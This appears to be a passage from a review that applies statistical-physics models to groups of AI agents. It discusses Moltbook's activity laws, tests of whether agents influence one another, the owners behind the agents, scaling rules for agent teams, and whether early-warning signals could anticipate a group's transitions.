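El and colleagues replaced every agent's inbox in each round, so only the latest messages counted. This approximates the wiki reasonably well. In a joint fit, the last 30 usernames predicted a newcomer's name with a coefficient of 0.83, and the 30 before those with only 0.19. But each wiki agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so the wiki is a favourable case for models with short memory.

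Even there, an agent's earlier wording affected its choices. When that wording differed from the majority on the page, the agent followed the majority 77 per cent of the time for near-synonyms, but only about half of the time for coined terms and habits such as capitalisation. A rule based only on other agents' choices omits this effect. The rule would probably need a larger correction for agents that keep notes for months, and shared records could preserve a group's habits after its members have gone. Morris (2026) argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (Fortune) that groups of agents resemble tribes with shared norms more than swarms whose members react to their neighbours.

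### Moltbook's statistical laws

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. It works like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities, comment, vote and follow one another, guided by instructions from their human owners. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed its first eight months, in which about 185,000 active agents wrote 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. The table compares the study's exponents with those others had reported for people.

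| Quantity | Moltbook | Human platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Tail of comments per post | 2.22 | 1.7–1.9 (Reddit) |
| Tail of subscribers per community | 2.40 | 1.86 (Reddit) |
| Growth of direct replies with comments | 1.03 | about 1 (Reddit) |
| Growth of upvotes with comments | 0.79 | about 1 (Reddit) |
| Decline of a discussion's growth with age | −1.23 | about −1 (Twitter) |

A law fitted to people can have the right form for agents and still give the wrong numbers. Moltbook's tail exponent of 2.22 means that discussions at least ten times as large are about 17 times rarer, compared with only 5 to 8 times rarer on Reddit. If a post has 1,000 comments instead of 10, Reddit's law predicts 100 times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook the average is only about 38 times as high. De Marzo and colleagues tested whether downvotes, the author's standing, the age of the post or contentious content could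 explain the gap in upvotes, and none of them did.

Among the laws fitted to Moltbook itself, the one for declining attention held up better over time than the one for the distribution of comments. Posts from seven different months followed nearly the same curve of declining attention, although the number of agents active each week fell from 124,000 to less than a tenth of that. The tail of the comment distribution was a clean power law at launch, but a lognormal curve, which falls off faster at the far end, fitted the full eight months better. A power law fitted in February would therefore have predicted too many very large discussions by August.

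De Marzo and colleagues also checked a model from physics, the critical branching process, in which each comment attracts one reply on average. In this model, the depth and width of a discussion with n comments both grow as √n, so their product grows as n. On Moltbook, depth grew only as n^0.1 and width as n^1.1, because agents mostly replied to the original post. The product still grew roughly as n, so it matched the theory although the mechanism was absent, as Phi-4-mini's exponent did on De Nobili's grid.

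These exponents describe finished discussions. De Marzo and colleagues did not fit a coupling or a field to the agents, and they made no forecast that later data could have contradicted.

### Do Moltbook's agents influence one another?

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested directly whether posts influence the agents that comment on them. They converted each post into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then compared an agent's 20 posts before a comment with its 20 posts afterwards. If the agent had been influenced, its later posts should be closer in meaning to the post it commented on. On average they were no closer than the earlier ones, and the results were similar for random posts from the same day.

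The researchers also tested whether agents write more of what others reward. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, separated the highest-scoring 30 per cent from the lowest-scoring 30 per cent, and checked which group the next ten posts resembled more. The agents moved towards their high-scoring posts no more than they appeared to when the researchers shuffled the scores.

Taken at face value, this means that J is close to zero for the subjects agents write about. The wiki's agents copied strongly, but that study measured whether they copied a name or a choice of wording at the moment of writing, while Li and colleagues measured the subjects of later Moltbook posts, which an owner's instructions may largely determine. Their test would also miss an agent that changes its mind within a discussion and then returns to its usual subjects.

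The same study shows how an order parameter can mislead. Individual posts remained very different from one another, but their average meaning barely changed from day to day because thousands of unrelated posts balanced out. That steady average could be mistaken for a settled consensus.

### Agents that choose their contacts

El and colleagues' rule predicted votes well on networks that were not used to fit it, but each of those networks stayed fixed throughout a discussion. Agents on Moltbook, by contrast, find their own contacts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that 85.9 per cent of first contacts between agents happened when one agent discovered a new post. The program that ranks posts therefore partly determines who influences whom, and a change in the ranking would change the couplings even if every agent kept the same response curve.

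Attention is also very uneven. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10 per cent of agents receive nearly half of all incoming interactions. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10 per cent of posts drew 96.64 per cent of upvotes. So an average over all posts poorly represents what an agent reads.

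Li and colleagues found that the most influential agents changed from day to day, so researchers cannot account for hubs by measuring them once. It is also hard to predict which agents will have many followers. In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026), an agent's follower count had a correlation of 0.43 with its approval score and 0.25 with its number of posts, which correspond to about 18 and 6 per cent of the variation in follower count.

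None of these studies measured how much accuracy a model would lose by assuming a fixed network. The wiki model suggests a way around this problem, which is to predict which page an agent will read and then how it will respond.

### People behind the agents and among them

Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 agents each. This matters for any formula that contains the number of agents, N. If all of one owner's agents acted identically, chance fluctuations in the average opinion would be about nine times as large as for 1.5 million independent agents.

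Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents acted without human prompting. The agents' software activates them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so Li took regular posting as a sign of autonomy. Li measured regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their mean. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li counted as autonomous, and 54.8 per cent scored above 1, which Li counted as human-influenced.

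The method probably undercounts autonomous agents. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and has the same probability p of posting at each wake-up. Its score is √(1 − p), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts on at least three-quarters of its wake-ups. With a constant p the score never exceeds 1, so the 54.8 per cent that scored above 1 must have posted in bursts. Human prompting could cause these bursts, but so could an agent posting more when a topic suits it.

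A few accounts can also dominate the data. Li found that four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all comments in the first two weeks. De Marzo and colleagues removed posts flooded with spam. These made up 0.8 per cent of posts but held about half of all stored comments. A coupling fitted to the unfiltered data would mostly describe the spam.

When people openly take part, a model needs a separate response curve for them. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compared language-model agents with people in a search for high-paying locations. An agent's copying was only weakly correlated with its payoff (0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two standard search algorithms). The agents copied others more than people did, so a coupling fitted to agents would overstate how much people copy. A forecast for a mixed group would also require measuring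 how people respond to agents and how agents respond to people.

### Tools and the performance of teams

In spin models, an agent's state changes only through its own bias, chance and the choices of other agents. An agent with tools can also look up the answer, run a program or alter a file that other agents then read. Researchers who study such agents usually predict whether a team will succeed rather than what it will agree on.

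Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, built the most extensive model of this kind. They tested nine language models on six benchmarks, each as a single agent and in four kinds of team, which made 260 combinations. (Anthropic withdrew one model before they could run it on two of the benchmarks.) Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member had less. The table shows the average score of a single agent and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

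| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |

The main rule they draw from this is that extra agents are unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The rule was right for 94 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark they used to check it, which covered software repair and command-line tasks. But a team may not help even when a single agent scores low. Single agents scored about the same on financial analysis and command-line tasks, but only financial analysis divided naturally into parts that agents could work on separately.

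The full model, described in an earlier version of the paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), is a regression with 20 parameters. Its inputs include the language model's general ability, the numbers of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and measures of coordination such as the number of messages. It accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in scores left out of the fit, or 41 per cent with a better measure of ability. A version with only four parameters, based on general ability, tools and agents, reached 36 per cent, so the coordination measures add very little. This is unsurprising, because Kim and colleagues assigned each kind of team the same coordination values on every benchmark, which means these inputs mostly just identify the kind of team.

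The model is much better at ranking the five arrangements than at predicting their scores. For combinations left out of the fit, it picked the best arrangement 87 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random choice and 54 per cent for a rule based only on ability. But the fit included other results from the same benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, the model predicted its scores poorly. In the published paper, they call the 45 per cent threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

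Tools also seemed to make coordination harder. In the regression, inefficient teams fall further behind as the number of tools grows, but this effect loses statistical significance when the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks.

The number of agents illustrates how easily a scaling law can fail outside its range. Kim and colleagues found that the number of reasoning turns grows roughly as

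2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

for a team of n agents. For 1,000 agents this gives about 400,000 turns. Yet *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) had already reported effective collaboration among more than a thousand agents, in a network that did not broadcast every message to everyone. The exponent 1.724 describes certain ways of organising small teams, and a designer can avoid it by limiting who hears what.

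A single agent's score is more useful than J or h to a developer deciding whether to add agents. However, the score does not indicate whether the team will converge on a shared mistake. A measured response curve is still the better way to predict that.

### Could a group give warning before it changes?

If fitted parameters go out of date, an operator might instead watch for signs that a transition is near, as ecologists and climate scientists have tried to do for years. The usual signs result from critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a transition. *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks* (2022) explains that the system's variance and autocorrelation (the similarity between its state at one moment and the next) then rise.

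In the mean-field equation with J = 1 and no field, an evenly split group takes about 1/(1 − β) choices per agent to recover from a small imbalance. This is 2 at β = 0.5, 5 at β = 0.8 and 20 at β = 0.95.

The first obstacle is that the method needs long observation. At β = 0.95, an operator would have to watch perhaps a hundred choices per agent to see several recoveries, but the groups that El and colleagues studied stopped after eight rounds. The method is more plausible for a large population that runs for months.

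Changes in the size of such a population can cause false alarms, because the variance of m is proportional to 1/N. When the number of active agents on Moltbook fell by more than a factor of ten, the variance of any average opinion there should have risen more than tenfold, even if no transition was near. An operator would have to correct for the number of active agents, and for owners who run many agents at once.

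A temporary burst of activity can also be mistaken for a warning that a system is close to critical. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) studies processes in which each event can trigger others, as a comment triggers replies. The branching ratio is the average number of events that one event directly triggers, and activity can sustain itself once the ratio reaches 1. If the ratio rises to 1.35 for a while and then drops, a standard fit that assumes a constant ratio gives a value just below 1, so the whole record seems close to critical even though the episode is over. Moltbook's launch was a burst of this general kind.

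These signals have had mixed results in other fields. Researchers have used them to predict failures in electrical grids and to reverse blooms of cyanobacteria. But Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) concluded in *Early warning signals* that slowing down does not always precede an abrupt change and can occur without one. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found no usable warning before honey bee colonies collapsed. It also cites earlier work on false alarms about sea ice and on the signals' limited value in lakes.

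Many changes in agent groups are likely to come without warning. If a developer updates the model behind every agent overnight, β can jump past the critical point without passing through the values at which recovery is slow. The majority in a small group can also flip by chance while β stays the same.

De Nobili and El and colleagues obtained their fluctuation peaks by changing the temperature step by step, so the peaks do not show whether an operator could have predicted a transition. To test this directly, researchers could slowly change one setting in running groups, such as how many other answers each agent sees, until each group switches. They would also run an equal number of groups with the setting held constant, choose the alarm level in advance, and count missed transitions and false alarms.
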